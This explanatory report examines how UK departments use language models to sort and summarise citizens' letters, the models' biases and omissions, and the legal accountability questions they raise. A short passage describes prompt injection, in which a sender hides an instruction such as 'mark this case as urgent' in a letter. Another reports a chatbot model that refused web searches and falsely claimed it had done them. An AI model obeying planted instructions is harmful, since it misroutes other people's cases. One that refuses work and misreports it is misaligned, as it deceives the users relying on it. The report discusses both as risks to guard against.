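# Accountability for language model triage in government

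## What language model triage is, and two British systems that use it

Language model triage is the use of a language model, a computer program trained on large quantities of text, to sort incoming letters, emails and case files by topic, urgency or relevance before an official reads them. The sorting determines who reads a document and when, and in some systems whether anyone reads it at all. Government offices first sorted their post by hand and later added keyword lists, spam filters and machine-readable forms. Language models can also handle free text, such as a rambling handwritten letter that fits no form, or an email that raises three subjects and names none of them in the subject line.

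An official who refuses a claim issues a decision, usually with reasons and a note on how to appeal, but someone whose letter is moved to a slower queue by a program receives no such notice. The sender sees only a late reply, or none, and cannot tell whether a filter or a backlog is responsible. European courts and public inquiries have dealt with automated credit scores, software that picks people for fraud checks and filters in mass surveillance, but seldom with a document that no human saw. Whether their rulings apply to a given filter depends largely on what it does to a document.

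### The path of one letter

A claimant might write by hand to the office that pays her benefit. She gives her new address on the first page and explains on the second that she left her husband after he hit her, and that she has no money for food until the next payment.

Post room staff scan both pages and store them as images. Character recognition software turns the images into text, guessing at words where the handwriting is poor. In some systems another program redacts, or masks, names, addresses, dates of birth and other details that would identify her. The language model then classifies the text, for example as "change of address" or "domestic abuse", and ordinary software uses that category to route the letter to a team or a queue. Another step may rank the letter against the rest of the day's post, or summarise it in a few lines. An official then opens the scanned pages, the summary,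 or a list that shows the letter as a reference number and a category.

Each stage works only from the output of the previous one. If the recognition software misreads "hit", the classifier may mislabel the letter. If the classifier labels the letter "change of address", the official who updates the address may never turn to page two. Anyone investigating why nobody helped this claimant would therefore have to examine the whole chain, most of which is not a language model. The assurance that a human sees every letter can also mean several things, depending on which of these outputs the human sees.

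### Labelling, ranking, summarising, withholding

A triage system can do four things to a document, and many systems do more than one of them.

Labelling assigns a category to a document without changing it, and the label usually determines which team gets the document. The letter above could accurately be labelled "change of address" or "domestic abuse", and each label would send it to a different team.

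Ranking orders documents by a score or by a flag that puts some above the rest. When the number of staff is fixed, moving one document up makes others wait longer.

Summarising gives the reader a shorter text to work from. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool does this for caseworkers. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, gives January 2026 as the planned date for live use. The immigration law service EIN reports that 9% of summaries in a pilot were inaccurate. Caseworkers can still open the full file, but those who don't may miss facts that the summary leaves out.

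Withholding keeps a document from human readers. In outright withholding, the program deletes the document, files it or sends a standard answer, and no person looks at it. Delay is a milder form, in which the document waits in a queue that somebody will reach later. In practice, delay can have the same effect as outright withholding. A letter about an eviction on Friday does not help its sender if an official opens it on Monday, and if staff never clear a slow queue, the documents left in it go unread. A filter's discard pile is all the documents it did not flag or pass on, whether the system deletes them, files them or leaves them waiting. Silent filtering is withholding or delaying documents without telling the sender or the reader.

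An operation can have a different effect from the one its form suggests. For example, "no reply needed" is technically a label, but once staff stop opening emails with that label, applying it withholds the email from them.

### Precision and recall

A filter for urgent letters can flag letters that are not urgent or miss letters that are. Precision, the share of flagged letters that are urgent, measures the first kind of error. Recall, the share of urgent letters that the filter flags, measures the second.

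The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, publishes precision and recall figures for one of its tools. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a program that checks about 2 million messages a month from people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for signs that the writer may come to harm. The program searches for particular words and phrases rather than using a language model. It multiplies each by a weight and flags the message if the resulting probability passes a threshold. A flagged message appears in red on the case manager's screen. In 2024 the tool had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7%.

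If 1,000 urgent messages come in, the program at that recall flags 797 of them and misses 203. At that precision, the 797 are among roughly 5,200 flagged messages, so case managers look at about 4,400 false alarms to find them. DWP says low precision is to be expected for such a rare outcome. This is fair, because when almost all messages are harmless, even a small rate of false alarms produces many of them. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 203 but add false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse. Where to set it is a judgement about how much staff time a missed message is worth, not a technical question about the software.

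Misses are harder to count than false alarms. Staff find false alarms when they open the messages the tool rated urgent, but to count misses, someone has to know which of the messages it rated non-urgent were urgent. According to the DWP record, the agents who supplied examples of urgent messages for building the tool had flagged only messages containing certain keywords, so some urgent messages without those words may be labelled non-urgent in the data. If the 2024 recall figure of 79.7% rests on the same kind of labels, the true figure could be lower.

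Many public bodies instead report accuracy, the share of all documents that the program classified correctly. This number is close to useless for rare events. If one message in a hundred is urgent, a program that flags nothing is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero.

The consequences of a missed message matter as much as the number of misses. According to DWP, case managers still review and answer all the messages the tool doesn't flag in the ordinary course of work, and they can add or remove flags. A miss therefore delays the response. The manual flagging that the tool replaced took over 24 hours.

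### Whitemail: the Department for Work and Pensions

DWP also uses a language model on its paper post. The best description of this system is DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an entry dated 27 November 2025 under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the template UK government bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. Departments write these entries themselves, so they are good evidence of how a system is meant to work but weaker evidence of how well it works.

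Whitemail is the department's word for post it has no automatic rules for handling, which is almost everything except its own forms. Booth (2025) reports in the Guardian article *White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader* that the department receives 25,000 whitemail letters and emails a day, from a population of more than 20 million claimants and applicants. The official entry gives the same daily number but counts only scanned paper documents.

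Two tools process this post. The Vulnerability Scanner looks for people who may need urgent help and sorts them under eight headings, including suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and drug and alcohol misuse. Whitemail Insights gives a letter one of nine topic labels, such as "change of address" or "change of bank", so that staff can pass it to the right benefit team. The consultancy Accenture supplied most of the developers.

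The order of steps follows the general path closely. Software checks that the scanned image is usable, converts it to text (handwriting included) and redacts the personal data. The text then goes to the Vulnerability Scanner. If the scanner finds signs of vulnerability, the letter's reference number and heading go into a daily report. An analytics team assesses that report before sending cases on to the benefit teams or to specialists, who can call up the original scan. If the scanner finds no such signs, the text moves on to Whitemail Insights for its topic label. (Elsewhere the entry has every letter receiving a topic label, flagged or not.)

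DWP says that it redacts protected characteristics as well as personal details, so that the model never analyses them. But mental health is one of the themes the scanner looks for, and a long-term mental illness can be a disability, which is a protected characteristic under British equality law. Removing every trace of disability would also remove some of the evidence the scanner needs. The redaction is presumably less thorough than that, but DWP does not explain what it removes and what it keeps.

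#### How the model scores a letter

Both tools use BART-large-mnli, a model that Facebook's AI researchers developed. It has about 406 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Today's large language models are far larger; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already had 175 billion. BART-large-mnli was trained for one narrow task, natural language inference, which the DWP tools put to a new use. It does not chat or follow instructions.

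In natural language inference, the model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how they relate. The premise may entail the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradict it, or do neither, which is called neutral. "She moved to Leeds in May" entails "She has changed address", contradicts "She has never moved", and is neutral on "She has lost her job". The model learned from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs labelled with the correct answers.

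Zero-shot classification turns this into a way of sorting documents under headings for which the model has had no training examples. The letter becomes the premise. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "This letter is about domestic abuse". The model produces one raw score for entailment, *E*, and another for contradiction, *C*. When several labels may apply to one letter, the usual implementation ignores the neutral score and computes

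score = e^*E* / (e^*E* + e^*C*)

which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the claimant's letter gets *E* = 2.0 and *C* = 0.5 for domestic abuse. Her score is then about 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8 the scanner flags her, and with a threshold of 0.85 it does not.

When the program can assign only one label, it converts the entailment scores of all the labels into shares that add up to 1 and chooses the label with the largest share. It therefore chooses a label even if none of them fits, unless it also requires a minimum score. DWP does not say which variant it uses for which tool.

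This design is attractive to a public body because adding a heading takes a new sentence and no new training data. However, the scores depend heavily on how the sentence is worded. The same page can get quite different scores for "This letter is about domestic abuse" and "The writer is afraid of her partner". During testing, which relied mostly on synthetic letters, DWP's developers adjusted the label synonyms and the confidence thresholds. Those adjustments determine which claimants reach the daily report, but DWP has not published the wording or the thresholds. It also measured Whitemail's precision and recall but has not published the results.

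The model also has a length limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, about a page or two of ordinary writing. A program has to cut a longer letter short or feed it in pieces, and the published entry does not mention either.

#### What DWP says about the effects

DWP describes Whitemail as a new service that runs alongside normal casework and replaces nothing. Staff assess each document case by case, to standards that the two tools do not influence, and the outputs do not affect whether a person gets a benefit or how much. For that reason, the entry has "N/A" under the question about appeals. In the entry, DWP also reports a data protection impact assessment, an equality analysis and a review by the Government Internal Audit Agency, and says that no key risk came to light at any stage.

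Andrew Western, a junior minister at the department, has taken the same line. Asked about the tool's effectiveness, he said in a written answer to Parliament that the scanning complements existing systems and flags letters for staff to review (Western, 2025, *Department for Work and Pensions*). He cited close work with operational teams and a positive effect on customers' experience, but gave no measurement. In a second answer, he said that the department automates some decisions and tells people when it has done so, but does not use AI to automate decisions about access to its services (Western, 2026, *Department for Work and Pensions*). On this view, flagging a letter with Whitemail is not a decision, and The Independent noted reports that claimants do not learn of the tool's use.

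If the description is right, a letter that misses Whitemail's daily report still gets a topic label and goes to a benefit team. The claimant waits longer and does not get a specialist's attention, but the letter is not withheld. That counts in the department's favour, and any criticism of the tool should start from it.

There is some tension within the entry, though, because DWP lists less time spent on manual sorting among the benefits. Staff who spend less time sorting presumably rely on the labels instead, so the tool has replaced part of that work. The topic label also matters more than the emphasis on vulnerability suggests, because a letter with the wrong label goes to the wrong team and waits there until somebody notices. How often this happens and how long the letters wait are not public.

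### Correspondence Triage: the Foreign Office

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) uses newer models and lets them do more. Its *Correspondence Triage*, an entry of 16 December 2025 under the same transparency standard, describes a tool that processes every email sent to the department's correspondence mailbox, which receives letters to ministers and enquiries from the public. The mailbox has received an average of 30,540 emails a month since the tool went live in March 2024. Staff used to identify the categories and fill in most of the fields by hand.

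After the usual spam filtering, the tool extracts names, addresses, places and the minister addressed. It then classifies the email in several ways and either recommends a follow-up or logs the details in the department's case management system. The older components are small models that the supplier, CEOX Services, trained on examples using Microsoft's AI Builder software. The newer ones are prompts, which are instructions in ordinary language, to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI released both models in April 2025.

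In one prompt, called "No Response Required", GPT-4.1 reads the email and returns true or false, with its reasoning and a citation. True means the email does not warrant a reply, because the language is offensive or the sender asks no policy question. Another prompt sorts emails into those to forward to another department, those to answer with a standard reply, and those that continue to the case system. FCDO publishes more test figures than DWP does for Whitemail, though not for every step.

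| Step | Model | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| No Response Required | GPT-4.1 | accuracy 0.9 |
| Email category (forward, standard reply or log) | GPT-4.1 | accuracy about 0.6; older model about 0.34 |
| Nature of the correspondence | GPT-4.1 | accuracy 1.0 |
| Case type named in an internal email | GPT-4.1 mini | accuracy 0.95 |
| Theme | GPT-4.1 | none available |
| Minister addressed | AI Builder | precision 0.95, recall 0.75 |

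Like any accuracy figure, the 0.9 for "No Response Required" is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of emails in the test and the kinds of error. If nine in ten test emails deserved a reply, a program that always returned "false" would also score 0.9. The errors could be harmless, with abusive emails sent to staff for an answer, or the program could have marked serious enquiries as needing no response. FCDO does not say how many errors were of each kind, or how many emails were in the test. If live mail resembled the test mail, about 3,000 emails a month would get the wrong answer at this step.

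The category step is weaker. At an accuracy of about 0.6, it would initially put some 12,000 emails a month in the wrong category, again assuming that live mail resembles the test. Comparing this with the old model is difficult. FCDO gives the old model's accuracy as 0.34, but the same entry lists an AI Builder model for email categories with an accuracy of 0.73 and does not explain the difference. The higher figure may come from cleaner text. That model's training examples were anonymised emails cut down to the part that indicates the category, whereas real emails arrive with greetings, signatures and forwarded threads. If that explains the difference, the drop from 0.73 to 0.34 shows that accuracy on clean excerpts is a poor guide to accuracy in a working mailbox.

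#### The supplier's content filter

The Foreign Office uses GPT-4.1 through Microsoft, which applies its own content moderation. If Microsoft's filter flags the incoming text or the model's output as offensive or too sensitive, the model returns nothing useful. The Foreign Office treats this as a known risk. It classes such emails as offensive, and staff can then review them by hand. The tool runs the "No Response Required" step early to catch these emails quickly.

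This arrangement is awkward for a foreign ministry, because people write to it about torture, sexual violence, killings and relatives in foreign prisons. A filter built for general use may fail to distinguish a detailed account of such things from the material it is meant to block. The email would then be marked the same way as an abusive one, because of a threshold that a private company set for all its customers. This may be rare, as FCDO reports no figures on how often the filter intervenes. But it is the only point in either British system where a supplier's general content policy can change what happens to a citizen's message to the government.

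#### Who reads the emails

FCDO states that staff review all emails after triage. The correspondence team member who receives a case can overwrite the predicted type and fields. Staff write and sign off the responses, although the tool may suggest a standard one for petitions and other repeat enquiries. FCDO, too, enters "N/A" under appeals.

Taken at face value, this means that the Foreign Office does not withhold emails outright either. The phrase "no response required" would then be advice to someone who still looks at the email. But the entry does not say what a review consists of. Staff might read each email in full before accepting the mark, or only glance down a list of marked emails, which would take much less time with 30,540 emails a month. The wording on blocked emails is also weaker than the general promise, since it says only that staff "can" review them. The tool deletes its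 data after 60 days, though much of the official and parliamentary correspondence remains in the separate case system. If an email never became a case, there may be only those 60 days to check what the tool did with it.

### Which law binds whom

Three European legal instruments often come up in disputes over automated sorting, and they do not all bind the same authorities. National administrative law also applies. In England and Wales, for instance, a person can ask the High Court for judicial review of a department's unlawful act, whether or not a computer was involved.

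The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how companies and public bodies in the European Union handle personal data since May 2018, and it also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and are made without meaningful human involvement. The United Kingdom kept the regulation as domestic law, called the UK GDPR, when it left the EU, and this version applies to DWP and the Foreign Office. Parliament has since relaxed its rule on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

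The AI Act is a newer EU regulation that treats AI systems rather like products. It places duties on providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and on deployers, who use it. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, many of which are classed as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, describes an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, that delayed several of those stages. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator, the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. An authority in the EU that runs a document filter therefore has no high-risk duties under the Act yet, but the GDPR already applies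 to it in full. The Act applies to suppliers outside the EU if they place their systems on the EU market, but not to a British department that sorts its own post in Britain.

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty of the Council of Europe, not EU law. The Council is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including all the EU countries and the United Kingdom. The Convention binds states and their authorities. Article 6 protects the right to a fair hearing, Article 8 private and family life, and Article 13 the right to an effective remedy. In the UK, the Human Rights Act 1998 requires public authorities to respect Convention rights and lets people rely on them in British courts.

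Two courts interpret these texts. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, is the final authority on EU law, including the GDPR and the AI Act. Most of the relevant cases are questions referred by national courts, and its answers bind the courts of every member state. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints against states under the Convention, normally after the applicant has tried the national courts. Its judgments bind the state in the case, and British courts must take them into account. British courts may also consider Court of Justice rulings made since the end of 2020, but are not bound by them. A new Court of Justice ruling on Article 22 therefore settles the point for a benefits office in Vienna or Dublin, but a British judge hearing a case against DWP does not have to follow it.

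## How language models go wrong when they sort and summarise

Neither DWP nor the Foreign Office publishes examples of the mistakes its filter makes. The best evidence comes from experiments, mostly on other kinds of text, such as medical notes, parliamentary debates and job applications. Many of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 that are well behind today's best, but the results are still relevant because public bodies keep models in service for a long time. Whitemail, for example, uses a model from the BART family, which dates from 2019.

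### Omissions

One trial did use government files. The Home Office's asylum tool summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the caseworkers who decide claims. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in which 60 caseworkers used the tool for eight weeks in early summer 2024 and 45 used it for another eight weeks that autumn. Each time, 15 colleagues worked without it. Caseworkers with summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% saving.

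Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups, found similar quality, and concluded that the tool had neither helped nor harmed. But the pilot shows only how caseworkers decide with the 91% of summaries that passed this check. In live use, checking every summary against its transcript would take up much of the time saved.

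The summaries also gave no page references, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source. In a survey after the first phase, about six of the 26 users who replied (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. In a later answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister repeated these error rates and added that the tool was not yet in operational use.

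Medical studies suggest that language models leave information out more often than they invent it. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient records. Most were positive, but where the physicians found errors, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences in a test of model-written clinical notes. They put the rate of invention at 1.47% and omission at 3.45%.

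In triage, omissions are also harder to catch than invented statements. A reader can catch an invented statement by checking the file and finding no support for it, but noticing an omission requires going through the whole file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Models may also leave out some kinds of content more than others. *DOCKET* (2026) compared the points models raised about proposed US regulations with those in comments from the public. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of the public's, while personal experience made up 0.8% of the models' claims and 5.8% of the public's. The study tested what models write about a rule, but the researchers expect a tool that summarises public comments to favour the same kinds of points. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time, and every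 model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

Newer models still have the problem. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers who did not know who or what had written each summary ranked the human one higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful, but rated GPT and Claude higher for coherence. An official could therefore get a summary that reads better than a human one but contains less information. However, the human summaries were reference texts from research datasets, and a clerk summarising dozens of letters in a hurry would not write as well.

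### Overstatement

A summary can also claim more than its source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, written by ten models, for three changes: a finding about some patients restated as one about patients in general, a past result put in the present tense, and a description turned into a recommendation. The odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overstated results in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models rarely did.

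When the prompt told the models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost twice as high as when it simply asked for a summary. A department therefore cannot assume that adding a line to the prompt will fix the problem.

Letters and interviews contain the same kinds of detail as scientific articles. If an asylum seeker says that police stopped him twice in 2021, a model could write in its summary that police regularly stop him. If he later repeats his original account, a caseworker might wrongly think he had contradicted himself. A legal opinion reported by EIN makes a related point, that the asylum tools do more than index existing sources because they create new text for the decision-maker to consider.

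### Wording, dialect and language

Two people can describe the same problem in different words, and a model may treat them differently. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) built 6,232 clinical scenarios by changing the patient's gender or the tone of a message while keeping the medical facts. It asked models and physicians whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed medical resources. The models changed their answers more than the physicians did, and they tended to recommend too much care, especially on the altered versions. In a benefits office, the same tendency would put letters that could wait into the urgent queue.

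One problem with dialect is that models can misunderstand it. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on questions rewritten in several varieties of English. On one general knowledge test, accuracy on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English fell by 7 to 20 percentage points when they were rewritten in Singaporean and African American English. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-2B, were small and are now old.

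The other problem is prejudice, which can affect even a letter that the model interprets correctly. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, paired sentences in seven dialects, including Bavarian, with standard German versions. Every model they tested linked dialect speakers with more negative traits, and the bias also affected decisions about them. It was stronger when the text explicitly identified someone as a dialect speaker. In 2026, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* reported negative associations with African American Vernacular English in at least nine of ten models from several parts of the world. Switching suppliers is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

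None of these experiments used handwriting. When recognition software misreads a page, the model receives odd spellings and broken sentences, which probably affect it much as unusual wording does. Someone who writes by hand in a second language could suffer from both misreadings and unusual wording.

### Men's and women's care records

The most detailed evidence on unequal treatment in public services comes from a London School of Economics study, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). Rickman took 617 real care records from a London local authority and made two versions of each that differed only in the person's gender. Four models summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

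Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike on these measures, but Google's Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. It used the word "complex", typically in "complex medical history", 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man had been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

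Rickman also searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms to check whether the models had made up diagnoses. He found 18 made-up diagnoses in about 1.6 million opportunities. The gap between men and women therefore came mainly from what Gemma left out of the women's summaries. Care managers rely partly on such records to decide who gets help and how soon.

The differences in the totals are modest, and both models were small and dated from 2024. The older BART model also showed some gender differences, but the version behind Whitemail was trained differently and sorts letters instead of summarising them. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence, because they would not describe a comparable situation with the genders swapped, so the study does not show how models handle one of the themes that Whitemail looks for. *Sense and Sensitivity* suggests that gender still affected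 some models' recommendations in 2026. Llama 3 and Gemma differed despite their similar size and age, so a department has to test the model it actually uses.

### The middle of a long file

A passage's position in a text can determine whether a model includes it in a summary. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates. They then had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and scored how closely the result matched the original speech.

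Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 covered early speakers best. The small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the end of the debate and left out many speakers in the middle. Speaking order had only a slight effect on GPT-5's summaries, so the problem may be shrinking. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results helped, but instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not. Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse, even when the model worked from official translations, perhaps because the translations had already lost something.

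The middle of a case file that has grown over several years also often contains old medical reports and letters. The remedy from the debates should be fairly easy to apply here, since a program can summarise each document in a file separately before combining the summaries.

### A preference for machine-written text

Ranking has another problem when only some senders use AI. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave models two descriptions of the same product or research paper, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose. The final study, published in PNAS in 2025, added films and used five models as both writers and judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

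*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the results from the published data. All five models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, but people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin found no sign that a model favoured its own text over other models' text, and could rule out an advantage of more than about four percentage points. A sender could therefore benefit from using any popular chatbot, without knowing which model the department uses. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this.) The evidence on research papers is weaker because people also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts in the 2024 version, so the models may just have recognised better writing.

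In the median run for which Żatuchin had the data, the order of the two texts also determined the choice for 40% of the items. A department that has a model rank letters by comparing them in pairs would need to run each pair in both orders.

Job applications are closer to the post a government office receives. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated shortlisting from 2,245 real CVs and machine-written versions of them. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written CVs. Telling the model to ignore where a CV came from, or having several models vote, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

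Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) have since tested newer models on a slightly different question in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. They had nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score cover letters written by eleven models. In the worst pairing, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place purely because of which model wrote their letter. Small models that people can run free on a laptop did worst. Because models wrote all the letters, the experiment cannot show whether current models still mark down human writing.

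The preference shrank sharply when the evaluators could also see the candidate's CV. This suggests, as a precaution in triage, extracting the facts from each letter and then ranking the letters on those facts.

### Text written for the model

A sender who suspects that a model reads the post first can write to influence it, most simply by using words that the filter probably looks for. If people hear that letters about suicide are handled sooner, some will mention it without meaning it, and a person in real danger who avoids the word will wait longer.

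A more direct method is prompt injection, placing instructions to the model inside the document. A model such as GPT-4.1 receives the department's instructions and the letter as one stretch of text, so it may treat a sentence in the letter, such as "mark this case as urgent", as part of its instructions. The sender can format the sentence so that an official is unlikely to notice it. Developers train models to resist this, but the training does not always work. The method would not work in the same way on Whitemail, although well-chosen wording could still raise a letter's score.

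A file may contain papers from someone other than the person whose case is at stake, such as a landlord, an employer or a former partner. Any of them might prefer that officials overlook something.

### When the supplier changes the model

A filter can start to behave differently even if nobody in the department has changed it. If the department uses a model over the internet, the supplier may update it, retire it or adjust the software around it, such as the content filter on the Foreign Office's emails. Departments can often keep a particular version by contract, but only until the supplier withdraws it. If a department runs its own copy of a model, as it can with BART, the model changes only when the department changes it.

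*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes an abrupt change between two versions of a model. Researchers using chatbots through public websites found that Gemini 3.0 Pro searched the web well, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, consistently refused to search and typically claimed falsely that it had. In the chatbots' "deep research" modes, the researchers could not tell which model they were getting. The services departments buy are more stable than public websites, but a new version can cause trouble there too, because the department has tuned its prompts and thresholds to the old one. A new model that is better on average may also be worse at spotting domestic abuse, so a recall figure measured on the old version may not hold for the new one.

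### More letters, and longer ones

Staff in many offices can't read everything they receive, which weakens the argument that these faults should keep models out of the post room. Citizens now use AI to write to the government as well. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in demand. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of these cases and more numerous in 60%. German social courts largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some submissions ran to over 4,000 pages.

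The collection relies on what officials and others believe caused the increases, some of which began before ChatGPT appeared. The rise is not universal either. Beckett (2026), in *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, reports that the European Ombudsman handled 54% more complaints in 2025, which the office attributes partly to chatbots suggesting that people complain to it. But first requests for documents from the European Commission fell from 6,938 to 6,434. That fall may not last, because Beckett is building a program that he expects to cut the work on such a request from a couple of days to less than an hour.

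Longer letters take more time to read, even if the number of letters stays the same. Guillaud (2026), in *L’IA pour faire des économies dans le secteur public ?*, cites one study in which AI-written letters made a better impression and another in which officials took longer to process them because of their roundabout style. The second study also found that plain language helped officials see what people needed.

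Refusing all automation therefore has drawbacks too. An office that can read 1,000 letters a day and receives 1,100 has 5,000 unread letters after ten working weeks. If staff read them in order of arrival, an urgent letter that arrives by then waits a week. Fees and limits on submissions would reduce the backlog, but they also deter poorer people. In a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, the government had introduced AI tools in response.

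### Comparing models with clerks

Human sorters also make mistakes because they skim, get tired and have their own prejudices. Rickman cites research in which models summarised health records better than people did. A model's error rate is hard to judge without knowing the error rate of the clerks whose work it would take over.

A fair comparison gives the model and the clerks the same documents. People who took no part in the sorting then decide which letters were urgent, without knowing who or what flagged them. The clerks work at their usual pace, since giving them an hour per letter would make them look better than they normally are. The comparison also includes the model's bad results, which the Home Office removed beforehand in its pilot. It has to cover the whole procedure, including any later stage at which someone might notice an urgent letter that was missed.

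Even a fair test can mislead if it yields only an average, because an average doesn't show whether the errors keep falling on the same people. Suppose that clerks and a model both recognise 90% of urgent letters. If one clerk misses a woman's urgent letter, she may write again, and her second letter will probably reach someone else. If the clerks' errors were fully independent, only one person in a thousand would still be unnoticed after three letters. If the model misses her first letter because of the way she writes, it will probably miss all three, along with letters from other people who write as she does.

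Clerks' mistakes are not fully independent, because clerks share training and office habits. When a model repeats an error, a single correction can fix it for everyone, whereas a manager would have to find each clerk's blind spots separately. But somebody has to discover the model's error first, and the evidence is among the items it discarded.

Adding a second model as a check may help less than hoped. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), four models from Google and OpenAI answered questions about cancer research papers. The few inventions and distortions came from the two smaller models and did not overlap, but the models tended to leave out the same information.

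## When a filter counts as a decision about a person

Both British departments present their filters as aids to staff, and neither offers an appeal against them. Governments often defend automated tools by saying that an official has the last word. *When is a decision automated* (2024), an article in the German Law Journal, gives the example of the Home Office, which defended an algorithm for visa applications this way. For an authority in the EU, the strength of this defence depends on Article 22 of the GDPR and how the Court of Justice interpreted that provision in a case about a credit score.

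### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her health, finances or reliability.

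The regulation does not define "decision". Under Recital 71, a passage in the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, a decision "may include a measure". The recital's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

An automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A public authority will usually need a law, because people rarely write to a benefits office under a contract, and someone who depends on the office for their income is hardly free to refuse consent. The law must also provide safeguards, including at least the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to challenge the decision. Letters to a benefits office are full of sensitive data, such as information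 about health, and using it in an automated decision requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### The SCHUFA case

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, according to Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

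OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018 and lost in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score was already a decision under Article 22.

There were good reasons to see a score as mere preparation for a decision. SCHUFA lends no money and has no contract with the people it scores. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, notes that a bank employee made the final decision, and that companies had generally assumed a human at the last step kept them outside Article 22.

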